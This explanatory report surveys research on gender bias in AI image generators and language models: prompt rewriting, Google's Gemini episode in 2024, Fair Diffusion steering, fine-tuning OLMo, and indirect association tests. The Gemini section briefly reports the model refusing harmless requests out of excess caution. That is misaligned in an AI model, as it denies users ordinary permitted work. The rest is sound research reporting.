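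| Grok-2 Image (xAI) | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 10% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

The instruction raised the average share of women across the 25 combinations from 52% to 75%, but the average distance from an even split hardly changed, falling from 37.0 to 36.6 percentage points. Grok-2 drew no women as chief executives or software engineers without the instruction, and only women with it. Three models drew only women as nurses in both cases.

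The wording of the instruction may explain much of the overshooting. A model that draws one picture at a time can't balance a batch, because it has no access to the other pictures. If the instruction "avoid stereotypes" leads it to draw a chief executive as a woman, it will do so every time. A rewriter that picks the gender at random avoids this problem because its choices balance out over many pictures.

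Ten pictures give only a rough estimate, and some percentages are based on fewer because the researchers left out people whose race did not fit their three main categories. With the instruction, the share of women in DALL-E 3's pictures rose by 30 percentage points for chief executives and 40 for software engineers, but changed little for nurses. Raza and colleagues' conclusion that the model responded little to the instruction therefore holds for nurses but not for the other two jobs. DALL-E 3 rewrites prompts automatically, so its results without the instruction probably already reflect some attempt to add diversity.

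Mind the Product found similar overshooting in ChatGPT in April 2026. Its tester used a new account without personalisation and asked for one picture each of 11 jobs. Seven showed men. When the tester added an instruction to avoid stereotypes, all 11 showed women by the article's count, although its description of the line cook still refers to a man. If each picture had been equally likely to show a man or a woman, all 11 would show women about once in 2,000 tries. Nine of the 11 women had roughly the same short dark hair. The ages hardly changed, so the doctor and the chief executive were still much older than the flight attendant.

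### Gemini in February 2024

The best-known failure of this kind of correction happened at Google. In early February 2024, the company added image generation to its Gemini app, using the Imagen 2 model. About three weeks later, it stopped the app from generating pictures of people. Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

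Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. In Raghavan's example, someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", so the app also varied the people in historical scenes, and some of the pictures were inaccurate or offensive. Over time, the model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

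A historical prompt can imply race and gender without stating them. "The founding fathers" does not mention race, for example, but the founders were white men. A rule that adds variety whenever a prompt leaves race or gender unstated will get such prompts wrong, so the system has to detect when the context already implies them. Raghavan did not say whether Gemini rewrote prompts or Google had changed the model itself, but either method could cause this mistake.

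Google promised to improve the feature significantly and test it extensively before turning it back on. Its generators now produce images of people again, but the people are not always varied. In Balestri's test of Gemini, a large majority were women.

OpenAI tests for the same mistake using prompts whose context determines who should appear, including "The founding fathers", and counts how often the people in the images match that context. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports scores of 92% for DALL-E 3 and 97% for its successor, GPT-4o's built-in image generator.

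### What current products do

The same document contains OpenAI's most detailed public statistics on gender. They cover prompts that don't specify gender, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", with 20 pictures for each.

| | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Men in pictures of individuals | 86% | 79% |
| Prompts for individuals that produced both men and women | 35% | 46% |
| Men in pictures of groups | 61% | 56% |
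| Prompts for groups that produced both men and women | 95% | 100% |

More than half of the prompts for individuals still produced 20 people of the same gender. That is a strong skew, because even a prompt with a 10% chance of producing a woman in each image would produce at least one in 88% of sets of 20. OpenAI also reports an average entropy of 0.27 for these prompts, on a scale where 1 means an even split. If every prompt had produced 79% men, the average would have been about 0.74, so most prompts must lean much further towards one gender than the overall share suggests.

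The figures for DALL-E 3 are surprising because OpenAI appears to have tested it through ChatGPT, where the rewriting was active. They also conflict with the company's earlier finding that the model drew mostly women. The earlier figure came from trial users' own requests, many of which may have explicitly asked for women, while the later test used only prompts that didn't specify gender.

In 2025, OpenAI planned to improve the balance by adding more diverse examples to the later stages of training. It has published no comparable figures since. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, has no section on demographic bias and doesn't mention rewriting prompts for diversity. The same is true of its September card for Images 2.5. OpenAI may still rewrite prompts, may have moved the correction into the model's training, or may have dropped the correction.

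### Skews that return without the rewriting

Prompt rewriting doesn't change what the model has learned. If a model draws a man for the word "surgeon", it will still do so whenever a prompt reaches it without an added gender. This happens if a developer uses the model without the rewriter, or if the rewriter fails to recognise that the prompt describes a person.

The rewriter unintentionally misses some requests. In OpenAI's example, a user asks ChatGPT for four pictures of two people who work at "The Bank of the People" and hold signs with the words "we the people". ChatGPT could pass this request on without adding any diversity.

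A rewritten prompt can also leave some of the people in a scene undefined, and the model then fills in the missing details from its own associations. In another of OpenAI's examples, the prompt described a woman playing the violin next to a male guitarist and gave only the guitarist's ethnicity. When the prompt described him as Asian, the violinist tended to look Asian too, but the word "African" did not have this effect.

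An overall average can hide such gaps. Suppose a rewriter handles 90% of requests for doctors and makes half of those doctors women, while the other 10% of requests reach the model unchanged and produce women 7% of the time. Women then make up about 46% of all the doctors, which looks almost balanced, but people whose requests the rewriter missed still see men nearly every time. An audit should therefore test the model with and without the rewriter, but usually only the company can do that.

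### Steering the model while it draws

A developer can leave both the prompt and the model's weights alone and change the path from noise to picture. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, did this with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their method extends guidance with two more predictions, one for "female person" and one for "male person". In simplified form, the model uses

$$\tilde{\epsilon} \pm s\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_F) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_M)\bigr]$$

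where $\tilde{\epsilon}$ is the usual guided prediction, $c_F$ and $c_M$ are the two encoded phrases, and $s$ is the strength of the steering. A plus sign moves the picture towards a woman and a minus sign towards a man. The program chooses the sign at random for each picture, with equal chances for an even split or, say, a 70% chance of a plus for 70% women.

The researchers tested the method on 150 occupations. Without steering, the pictures leaned towards women for 64 occupations and towards men for 86. With steering, the median share of women in each group was between 46% and 54%. The composition of the pictures changed little, so a steered picture of a firefighter still showed the same kind of scene.

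Some jobs remained unbalanced. "Dishwasher" was the clearest failure, because the model often drew the kitchen appliance instead of a person. Steering towards non-binary people gave unreliable results, probably because the model had learned little about how to draw them. The researchers also warn that anyone could use the method to make pictures more stereotyped.

Developers also have to specify when the system should steer. Friedrich and colleagues suggest a lookup table that lists the affected jobs and the instructions for each. As with prompt rewriting, images of a job missing from the table keep their original skew.

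Later methods change the encoded prompt instead. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) tested one on FLUX with 100 pictures per job. FLUX's default pictures of carpenters and judges were severely skewed, and both the new method and the older ones it was compared with made them much more varied.

A set of images with equal numbers of men and women can still have depiction bias, such as showing men at work and women posing for the camera. Chakraborty and colleagues correct this by giving images of men and women the same layout in the early steps of generation, for example the first 20 of 50 steps with Stable Diffusion 2.0. Their test prompts already specify gender, so developers need other methods to change which gender appears by default.

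### Training the model towards a target

Further training can change the associations themselves. Esposito and colleagues trained models on balanced pictures, which worked for Stable Diffusion 1.5 but hardly changed SDXL. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) had Stable Diffusion 1.5 generate its own pictures and corrected the model when the balance was wrong, without using any new pictures of workers.

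One step of their training works roughly like this. The model generates a batch of pictures for a prompt such as "a photo of the face of a surgeon, a person", and a classifier estimates the gender of each face. The program then finds the smallest set of changes that would bring the batch to the target. If nine out of ten faces are male and the target is five, it picks the four male faces that the classifier scores as closest to female and trains the model to draw women from the random noise that produced them. The other six should stay the same. Two further penalties keep the new pictures similar to the originals and the faces realistic.

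When the researchers trained the model by working backwards through all the denoising steps, the corrections from different steps multiplied one another and became so large and erratic that training made no progress. They solved this by treating each step separately and giving all the steps equal weight.

The model was trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others. The bias score is the difference between the shares of men and women, averaged over the occupations. A score of 0.67 corresponds to about 83% of one gender, and 0.23 to about 62%.

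| Method, applied to Stable Diffusion 1.5 | What it changes | Gender bias score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.67 |
| debiasVL | Removes a gender direction from the encoded prompt | 0.98 |
| Unified Concept Editing | Edits weights that connect words to the picture | 0.59 |
| Ethical intervention | Adds a sentence about equality to the prompt | 0.56 |
| Concept Algebra | Removes a gender direction from the noise prediction | 0.47 |
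| Shen and colleagues, gender only | Trains the text encoder | 0.23 |
| Shen and colleagues, gender and race together | Trains the text encoder | 0.16 |

With 60 pictures per job, even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.10 by chance, so a score of 0.23 is closer to balance than it may look. The most surprising result came from debiasVL, which was supposed to remove gender from the prompt but left almost every job with pictures of a single gender. If the encoded prompt contains no clue to gender, the denoising network must still generate a person, and it may default to one gender.

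Training only five artificial words placed in front of every prompt gave a score of 0.24, almost as good as training the text encoder. Training the denoising network gave 0.22 but sometimes spoiled the skin texture. In some pictures, the network also learned to exploit the classifier's errors, so the classifier labeled one gender where a person would see the other. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend training the parts that process the text, and they used a separate classifier to evaluate the results.

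Correcting the balance of one attribute can worsen the balance of another. When the researchers balanced only race, the gender bias score rose from 0.67 to 0.74. When they balanced gender and race together, the share of people aged about 40 or older fell from 20% to 15%. When they also set a target of 25% for this age group, its share rose to 24.8% and the gender balance did not get worse.

The correction was also weaker on prompts unlike those used in training. On 40 more varied prompts from LAION's captions, such as one for an oil painting of a philosopher, the model trained on both gender and race had a gender bias score of 0.32. This was twice its score on the standard prompts, but still the lowest of the methods tested.

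Debiasing can also make a model worse at following explicit requests. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) reports that many methods overcorrect. After such a method balances the genders in images for "doctor", the model often has trouble drawing a man when the prompt specifies a male doctor. Tests that use only gender-neutral prompts would miss this failure.

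### Which balance to aim for

Steering and fine-tuning can aim for almost any gender balance, so a developer has to choose one. The researchers who built these methods mostly leave that choice to others. *FairGen* (2025) steers a model towards any preset distribution but treats the definition of a fair distribution as outside its scope. Friedrich and colleagues say they do not argue for any particular proportion.

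The best argument for an even split applies to people who see only one picture. If the generator matches the workforce, about three out of four people who ask for an American surgeon will get a man, and they won't see any of the women generated for other users. With an even split, each person is equally likely to get a man or a woman. An even split may also weaken stereotypes, since participants in the experiment with sets of six faces became less biased after seeing both men and women.

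Friedrich and colleagues suggest that pictures of women and men in jobs unusual for their gender could encourage young people to follow their interests, and that advertisers might want to overrepresent a group for a time. The main objection to both ideas is that the pictures would give a false impression of who does the work now.

The strongest argument for matching the workforce is that some users may need an accurate impression, such as someone illustrating a report on hospital staff. Anyone can also check the pictures against official statistics. But developers have to choose which country to match. In 2022, OpenAI wanted to reflect the world's population. In 2023 it conceded that its defaults might not match any specific culture or region, and in 2025 it named defaults adapted to the user's location as an eventual goal. Even local statistics can't provide a target for "a happy person",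 and matching them would reproduce existing inequalities in the pictures.

A third option is to reproduce the gender balance of the training data. The developer then doesn't have to decide how many women to show in each of several hundred jobs, and avoids corrections that go wrong as Gemini's did. The model is also useful to researchers studying what the web contains. However, captions and filters have already shifted the balance in the training data, so a model that reproduces it is not neutral about gender.

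Finally, the developer can leave the balance to the user, who knows what the picture is for. A teacher may want a woman engineer on a poster, while a film-maker may need an all-male crew for a scene set in 1900. OpenAI and Google say their systems should follow such explicit requests. OpenAI also points to personalisation settings and says its measurements don't imply a single correct balance. But a user who asks only for "a doctor" gets whatever default the developer has chosen.

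## How fine-tuning changes the gender a language model gives to a worker

When a user asks a language model for a short story about a surgeon without giving the surgeon's gender, the model has to pick one or write around it. Before fine-tuning, the model relies on patterns in its training text, much as an image generator relies on its training pictures. Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, can greatly change which gender the model picks. In most tests of stories about jobs, fine-tuning has increased the share of women, often beyond their share of the real workforce, but carpenters and mechanics have remained mostly men.

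### What a base model learns from text

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Training adjusts it to give the actual next word in each passage a higher probability. Suppose the training text contains 100 sentences that begin "The surgeon picked up", of which 80 continue with "his" and 20 with "her". If the model gives "his" the probability $p$ and "her" the rest, its average error is

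$$-0.8\log p - 0.2\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest at $p = 0.8$. Ideally, then, a base model copies the proportions in its data.

Researchers found gender associations in language software long before chatbots. Word embeddings, common in the 2010s, give each word a fixed list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues took the numbers for "computer programmer", subtracted those for "man" and added those for "woman", and the nearest match was "homemaker". They proposed a way to remove such associations, but Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg argued in 2019 that this kind of correction mostly hid the bias.

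The associations also appeared in later models that write whole texts. In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) asked four models who the pronoun referred to in ambiguous sentences such as "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late". The models were three to six times as likely to choose the job that fits the stereotype for the pronoun's gender. Their choices matched people's beliefs about jobs better than they matched official statistics.

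The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models, so researchers can search it for the source of gender bias. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) studied Dolma, the collection of about three trillion words and word fragments used to train the first OLMo 7B. For each of 220 jobs, they retrieved 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words in sentences that mentioned the job. Only 28 jobs appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" was the most female-leaning, at 84.8%.

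They then had the base model continue openings such as "On a typical day, the nurse". The share of women in these texts followed the share in Dolma closely but was 8.5 percentage points lower on average. Some of this difference may come from how they measured the shares. They counted every gendered word in Dolma but discarded generated texts that contained both male and female words, which tends to push the shares away from an even split.

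### The stages of fine-tuning

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe how the institute turned a newer base model into a chatbot in three stages.

The developer collects prompts with good answers, and the model learns to predict those answers the same way it earlier learned to predict web text. OLMo 3's chat version used about 2.15 million examples. Other language models wrote many of the answers, and its developers replaced answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1.

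**Preference pairs.** The model now gets two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. A common method, direct preference optimization, minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ the rejected one, $\pi$ the probability that the model gives an answer, $\pi_0$ the probability it gave before this stage, $\beta$ a strength setting and $\sigma$ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The error shrinks as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. OLMo 3 used about 260,000 pairs. In many of them, a large model wrote the preferred answer and a very small one the rejected answer.

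In **reinforcement with checkable rewards**, the model produces its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that this method uses a fixed rule to judge success, while older methods used a second model trained to predict human approval. In mathematics, for instance, a program can compare the answer with the known solution.

Any of these stages can change the gender a model gives to a worker, even if nobody intends it. If the example answers contain many stories about women scientists, the model learns to write such stories. The preference stage compares whole answers, so it can strengthen any trait that is more common in the preferred ones.

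### The first OLMo after fine-tuning

Thaler and colleagues also tested two fine-tuned versions of the first OLMo 7B. One was trained on example answers, and the other, called Instruct, was trained on both example answers and preference pairs. The table shows how many percentage points the share of women in the generated texts was above or below the share in Dolma.

| Group of jobs | Base model | After example answers | After preference pairs |
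|---|---|---|---|
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Architecture and engineering | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Computing and mathematics | −5.7 | +18.5 | +46.6 |
| Cleaning | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
| Construction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| Average over all jobs | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |

The increase was very uneven. Thaler and colleagues' other scores imply that women's share in Dolma, the training text, was about 19% for architecture and engineering and about 13% for construction. In the Instruct model, the first share rose to about 70% but the second only to about 23%, which widened the gap between them from about 6 percentage points to about 47.

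Both fine-tuned versions answered requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a nurse", while the base model continued unfinished sentences. This difference was hard to avoid because a base model can't reliably follow requests, but it may explain part of the jump between the base model and the fine-tuned versions. It can't explain the further rise after training on preference pairs, because both fine-tuned versions received the same prompts.

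### Four checkpoints of OLMo 3

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (October 2026), Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak followed a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, through all three stages. They used four checkpoints (saved copies), the base model and the model after each stage, to generate 19,200 stories of up to 300 words. The stories were about people with and without a university education in 15 jobs, from carpenter to secretary. Half the prompts stated the person's gender. The other half left it open and asked the model to "fill in any missing details (for example: name, gender, ethnicity)".

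Another language model then labelled the gender of each main character. On the stories with a stated gender, its label was right 90.5% of the time, wrong 5.5% of the time and "none" for the rest. Counting pronouns would not have worked for about 16% of those stories, which were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns.

Gadhia and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of a woman are the number of women per man, so a 20% share of women means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Compared with the base model, the odds were 2.31 times as high after training on the example answers, 2.77 times as high after training on the preference pairs and 3.14 times as high after reinforcement learning. The effect of an odds ratio on a percentage depends on the starting percentage, as this table shows with four invented starting percentages.

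| Women with the base model | After example answers (2.31) | After preference pairs (2.77) | After reinforcement (3.14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| 20% | 37% | 41% | 44% |
| 50% | 70% | 73% | 76% |
| 90% | 95% | 96% | 97% |

Most of the shift had happened by the end of training on example answers. The later increases are less certain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily (1.72 to 3.11 after the example answers, 2.14 to 4.62 after reinforcement). As with the first OLMo, the base model received a differently worded prompt.

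The job mattered far more than the stage of training. The odds that a worker was a woman were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, 7.40 times as high for a nurse, 1.10 for a doctor, 0.23 for an engineer, 0.016 for a mechanic and 0.006 for a carpenter. If half of a model's artists were women, then 89% of its secretaries, 19% of its engineers and fewer than 1% of its carpenters would be women. Tripling the odds would hardly change the figure for carpenters, and a user who asked for ten stories about them would probably still read only about men.

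Gadhia and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning raised the rate of women across jobs while the base model's stereotypes persisted. The odds ratios alone can't establish that the stereotypes persisted, because the statistical model used to calculate them assumes that each training stage multiplies the odds by the same factor for every job. The separate results for each job are better evidence. Workers in jobs done mostly by men remained the least likely to be written as women, and for all but the most male-dominated jobs, the models wrote about women more often than women's share of those jobs in the American workforce would suggest.

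A university education doubled the odds that the model made the worker a woman. A higher temperature, which makes word choice more random, lowered those odds, as expected if a woman is often the model's most likely choice.

The fine-tuned models chose women more often, but when the prompt stated the gender, their stories about women were less varied than their stories about men. The researchers measured how much the content varied among stories written from the same prompt. In the base model, stories about women varied slightly more than stories about men. After every stage of fine-tuning they varied less, by roughly half a standard deviation. This difference largely disappeared when the prompt left gender open.

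### Why the fine-tuning data don't explain the shift

The example answers contain slightly more female words than male ones, but the difference is far too small to explain odds that more than double. Gadhia and colleagues counted about 2.41 million female words and 2.24 million male words, a female surplus of 7.7%. A model that matched this ratio would write about 52 women for every 48 men. Mentions of most of the 15 jobs leaned towards men, so by that measure the data should have pushed the model the other way.

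The results for the first OLMo are puzzling in the same way. Its example answers paired jobs with male words 61% of the time. Thaler and colleagues suggest that this was balanced enough to raise the share of women, but their figures for groups of jobs don't fit that explanation. Computing and mathematics had the highest share of male examples (72%), yet the share of women in the model's texts rose well above Dolma's. For installation and repair, the share of women stayed below Dolma's even though 52% of the examples were female.

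The preference pairs may better explain the change. Preferred answers leaned towards men by 12.8% on average, and rejected ones by 20.4%. Training on these pairs teaches a model to favour the preferred answers over the rejected ones, so it can push the model towards women even though both sets lean towards men.

The audit also leaves much of OLMo 3's training unexamined. The labels for job mentions came from the users' prompts, not from the answers the model learned to write. According to Ettinger and colleagues, the chat version also started from a model already trained on examples of step-by-step reasoning, not directly from the base model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that there were about 2.3 million of these examples, written by two other models.

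A total can also hide a small but influential part of the data. If 5,000 of the examples were stories about women at work with 20 female words each (invented figures), they would add only 100,000 female words, less than the surplus of about 172,000, but they might be nearly all the examples that resemble a request for a story about a worker. The models that wrote the answers may already have tended to make workers women, and OLMo 3 could have learned this tendency from them. Testing this would require counting the male and female main characters in the stories alone, and ideally retraining the model without those stories.

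OLMo 3's base model already wrote about women more often than their share of the workforce would suggest for nearly all of the 84 jobs that Gadhia and colleagues considered, whereas the first OLMo's base model wrote about them less often than their share. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and reasoning examples in the later part of OLMo 3's base training. A recent base model may therefore have learned some chatbot behavior before fine-tuning officially begins.

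### Overcorrection in other models

Chatbots from other developers show a similar pattern. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models from OpenAI, Google and Meta for story openings about people in 106 jobs. At least 80% of the characters were women in 35 of the jobs, and at least 80% were men in five. Depending on the model, the share of women averaged 14 to 29 percentage points higher than in the workforce.

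For all ten models, the ranking of jobs from most female to most male agreed more closely with people's ratings of how masculine each job seems than with the gender makeup of the workforce. This may partly reflect the labour statistics, which often combine jobs that people had rated separately. Either way, the models had moved most jobs towards women but kept the stereotyped order.

Chen and colleagues attribute the excess of women to fine-tuning, partly because GPT-2 XL, which was built before such training was common, wrote about men in 82% of its stories. But GPT-2 XL is also much older and smaller, and it was trained on different text, so this comparison is weaker evidence than following one model through its training.

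A model that shifts towards women can still give nearly every worker in a job the same gender. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) generated 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 jobs with GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. In the typical job, three of the four models gave at least 99% of the profiles the same gender. In 27 of the 164 combinations of job and model, the majority gender was the opposite of the real one, and in 20 of those 27 the model's majority was women. Women are 23% of American chefs but were the majority of the chefs generated by each of the four models, and Gemini made 78% of its engineers women, compared with 15% in reality. The models still made truck drivers, electricians and construction workers men.

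The image generators that drew no women as chief executives made a similar flip when the prompt asked for diversity, drawing only women.

Some tests found little or no lean towards women. In *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026), GPT-3.5 wrote 360 job stories, 172 of them about women, and leaned most towards men in manual and some technical jobs. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) reports a gap of about 2% between men and women before the researchers applied their correction. After the correction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 12 women and 12 men for 21 of 25 jobs, which is far too regular for independent choices. GPT-4 Turbo, given the same correction, overrepresented women in 68% of the jobs and men in none.

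### Animal stories with almost no female characters

Fine-tuning doesn't seem to have given models a general preference for female characters, since they rarely wrote female main characters in a test that used stories about animals instead of jobs. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, gave six models a line in which an animal says it must go somewhere, such as a river or a farm, and had them continue the story in up to three sentences. Over 23,800 stories about seven kinds of animal, 57.2% of the main characters had neutral pronouns or none, 40.6% were male and 2.2% were female.

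The last column of the table, calculated from the published shares, leaves out the characters without a gender.

| Who wrote the stories | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Female among gendered characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
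| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

The human stories came from about 1,300 volunteers, many of them readers of the online magazine *The Pudding*, who completed nearly the same line as the models. Finkley and colleagues say the models were six times less likely than people to write a female character. But people completed only the river version, where the models wrote female characters 2.8% of the time, so the fairer figure is nearly five times. In that version, the models also wrote fewer male characters than people did (31.6%).

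Finkley and colleagues argue that a preference for neutral language can erase female characters while many male ones remain. Walsh suggests in *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (UW News, August 2026) that companies use neutrality to avoid gender bias. The study can't confirm this, because it didn't test any base models. People also wrote nearly half their animals without a gender, since English allows "it" for a rabbit but hardly for a nurse. GPT-5.1 made 99.3% of its birds neutral but more than 77% of its dogs, bears and pigs male, so it doesn't seem to follow a general rule of preferring neutral words.

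### The default and the association

OLMo 3 7B Instruct appears in both studies. It is the last of Gadhia and colleagues' four checkpoints, and its animal stories were the most neutral in the other study. For most jobs, it chose women more often than their share of the workforce would predict, but it made only 3.2% of its animals female. Its lean towards women therefore seems limited to stories about workers, or to prompts that ask it to fill in a gender.

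For many jobs, a fine-tuned model makes the worker a woman by default where an older or less tuned model would have made the worker a man. The link between jobs and gender also changed, but only for some jobs. In the first OLMo, engineering and science moved from mostly men to mostly women, which a uniform shift toward women across all jobs would not explain. Manual work remained the most male category in every study that reported it, and the gap between manual and professional jobs sometimes grew.

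Fine-tuning could have produced these results by weakening the model's association between men and engineering, or by teaching the model to give the engineer in a story a woman's name while leaving that association in place. Both would produce the same stories, so telling them apart takes either measurements inside the model or tasks in which it doesn't have to choose a character's gender, such as pairing names with words.

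## Indirect tests for associations a language model no longer states

A language model that writes many stories about women engineers may still link engineering more closely with men. Researchers test for such links indirectly, without asking the model about the stereotype. In these tests, chatbots that reject sexist statements have often paired women's names with home and men's names with work. Researchers disagree about how much these pairings matter in ordinary use, and some newer models show fewer of them.

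### A statement and a word list

A direct test gives the model a statement such as "women are bad at managing people" and records whether it agrees. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagreed with such statements.

In one indirect test, the model must write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each of 14 words. Seven of the words are about home life, such as "parents" and "wedding", and seven are about work, such as "management" and "salary". The prompt doesn't mention women, men or ability. Jessica Hullman's blog post *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (2024) describes a typical answer, in which the model puts "Julia" next to "home" and "parents" and "Ben" next to "career".

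Explicit bias is a stereotype that a model states or endorses in answer to a direct question. Implicit bias is a stereotyped association that shows only in indirect tasks. The terms come from psychology. The implicit association test for people measures reaction times, while the version for language models records which name the model picks, so the scores aren't comparable. Bai and colleagues use "implicit" only to refer to indirect measurement, and make no claim about whether a model is conscious of anything.

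### Scoring the word list

If the model gives Julia $h$ of the seven home words and Ben $k$ of the seven work words, the score is

$$\frac{h}{7} + \frac{k}{7} - 1$$

It is 1 if every word follows the stereotype, 0 if the pairs show no lean and −1 if every word goes against the stereotype. (The formula printed in the paper divides by how often each name appears, which gives slightly different values for some uneven answers.)

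In one answer about school subjects, GPT-4 assigned five of the seven sciences, including physics and engineering, to "boy" and five of the seven humanities and arts subjects to "girl". The score for this answer is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. A single answer is weak evidence, because assigning each word by coin toss would produce a score at least that high about 9% of the time. Bai and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with different words and phrasings, using 33,600 prompts in all.

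They tested eight chatbots in the spring of 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus, three sizes of Llama 2 and the small model Alpaca. Of the 21 stereotypes, four concerned gender or sexual orientation. All eight models linked science more with boys than with girls. On average, the models also linked women with home and with words for weakness. For sexual orientation, the models' associations favoured gay people. The larger models tended to score higher than the smallest ones.

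### From word pairs to decisions

The researchers also asked the models to make decisions, because pairing "Ben" with "office" does no harm by itself. In one prompt, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple running a workshop on weddings and another on management, then suggests who should lead each. All the models except the smallest Llama 2 tended to give Julia the wedding workshop and Ben the management workshop.

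The decisions were less biased than the word lists. The models also refused about 20% of the decision prompts but none of the word-list prompts, apparently because the latter don't resemble the requests that developers train models to refuse.

GPT-4 also showed less bias when it judged one person at a time than when it had to divide two subjects between a man and a woman. When judging one person, it supported a female student studying science 91% of the time, compared with 100% for the humanities. An employer who asks a chatbot to assess each applicant separately may therefore see less bias than one who asks it to match two applicants to two jobs.

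To find out how well the word list predicts decisions, Bai and colleagues fitted this model to GPT-4's answers:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + 0.986\,b$$

Here $b$ is the word-list score and $p$ is the probability of a decision that disadvantages the stereotyped group. A one-point rise in the score multiplies the odds of such a decision by $e^{0.986}$, or about 2.68. If decisions were evenly split at a score of 0 ($a = 0$), 60% would follow the stereotype at GPT-4's science score of 0.43, and 73% at a score of 1. The score does predict decisions, but far from exactly. The estimate also pools all the stereotypes, and the strength of the relationship varied between categories.

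The two tests weren't independent, however. GPT-4 did both in response to a single prompt, so its word pairs were already in the text when it made the decision. It may have given Ben the management workshop partly because it had just written "management – Ben". The word pairs might predict the decisions less well if the two tests were run in separate conversations. The decisions also reused the themes of the word lists, which the researchers acknowledge may make the test less realistic.

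### Direct and indirect scores side by side

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, tested six chatbots for the same stereotypes directly and indirectly. In the indirect test, the model fills two blanks in a sentence such as "___ is associated with career, and ___ is associated with family", choosing from five men's names and five women's names. An answer counts as stereotyped only if both names fit the stereotype. In the direct test, the model rates how much it agrees with a sentence that contains words such as "men" and "women".

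The experiment had 200 trials for each combination of six models, six stereotypes and two versions, for a total of 14,400. The table gives the share of stereotyped answers for the three gender stereotypes, with the indirect version first.

| Model | Career and family | Occupations | Science and arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94% / 12% | 100% / 38% | 70% / 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% / 21% | 95% / 55% | 66% / 14% |
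| Llama 3.1 405B | 78% / 38% | 89% / 53% | 59% / 10% |
| GPT-4o | 81% / 14% | 97% / 26% | 79% / 1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% / 4% | 95% / 20% | 43% / 0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 48% / 0% | 73% / 0% | 55% / 1% |

The two percentages in each cell have different baselines, so the difference between them overstates the gap in bias. A model that never endorses a stereotype scores 0% on the direct version. On the indirect version, a model that picked two different names at random would score about 28%, and one that always picked a man and a woman but placed them at random would score 50%. Zhao and colleagues don't give a baseline for the indirect version. GPT-4 Turbo's 43% for science may therefore show no bias, while its 95% for occupations is far above both random scores.

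The direct scores for occupations aren't especially low either, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreeing with more than half of the statements. The researchers chose these occupations because official statistics show a large gender gap in them, so agreeing that a job "is associated with" men may describe the workforce.

### Preference training on small models

The 14,400 trials compare finished chatbots, so they can't show what fine-tuning changed. To test this, Zhao and colleagues trained two small base models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, on preference pairs that favour harmless answers, and repeated both tests every 100 steps. Explicit bias fell until it almost disappeared, while implicit bias stayed within a narrow range.

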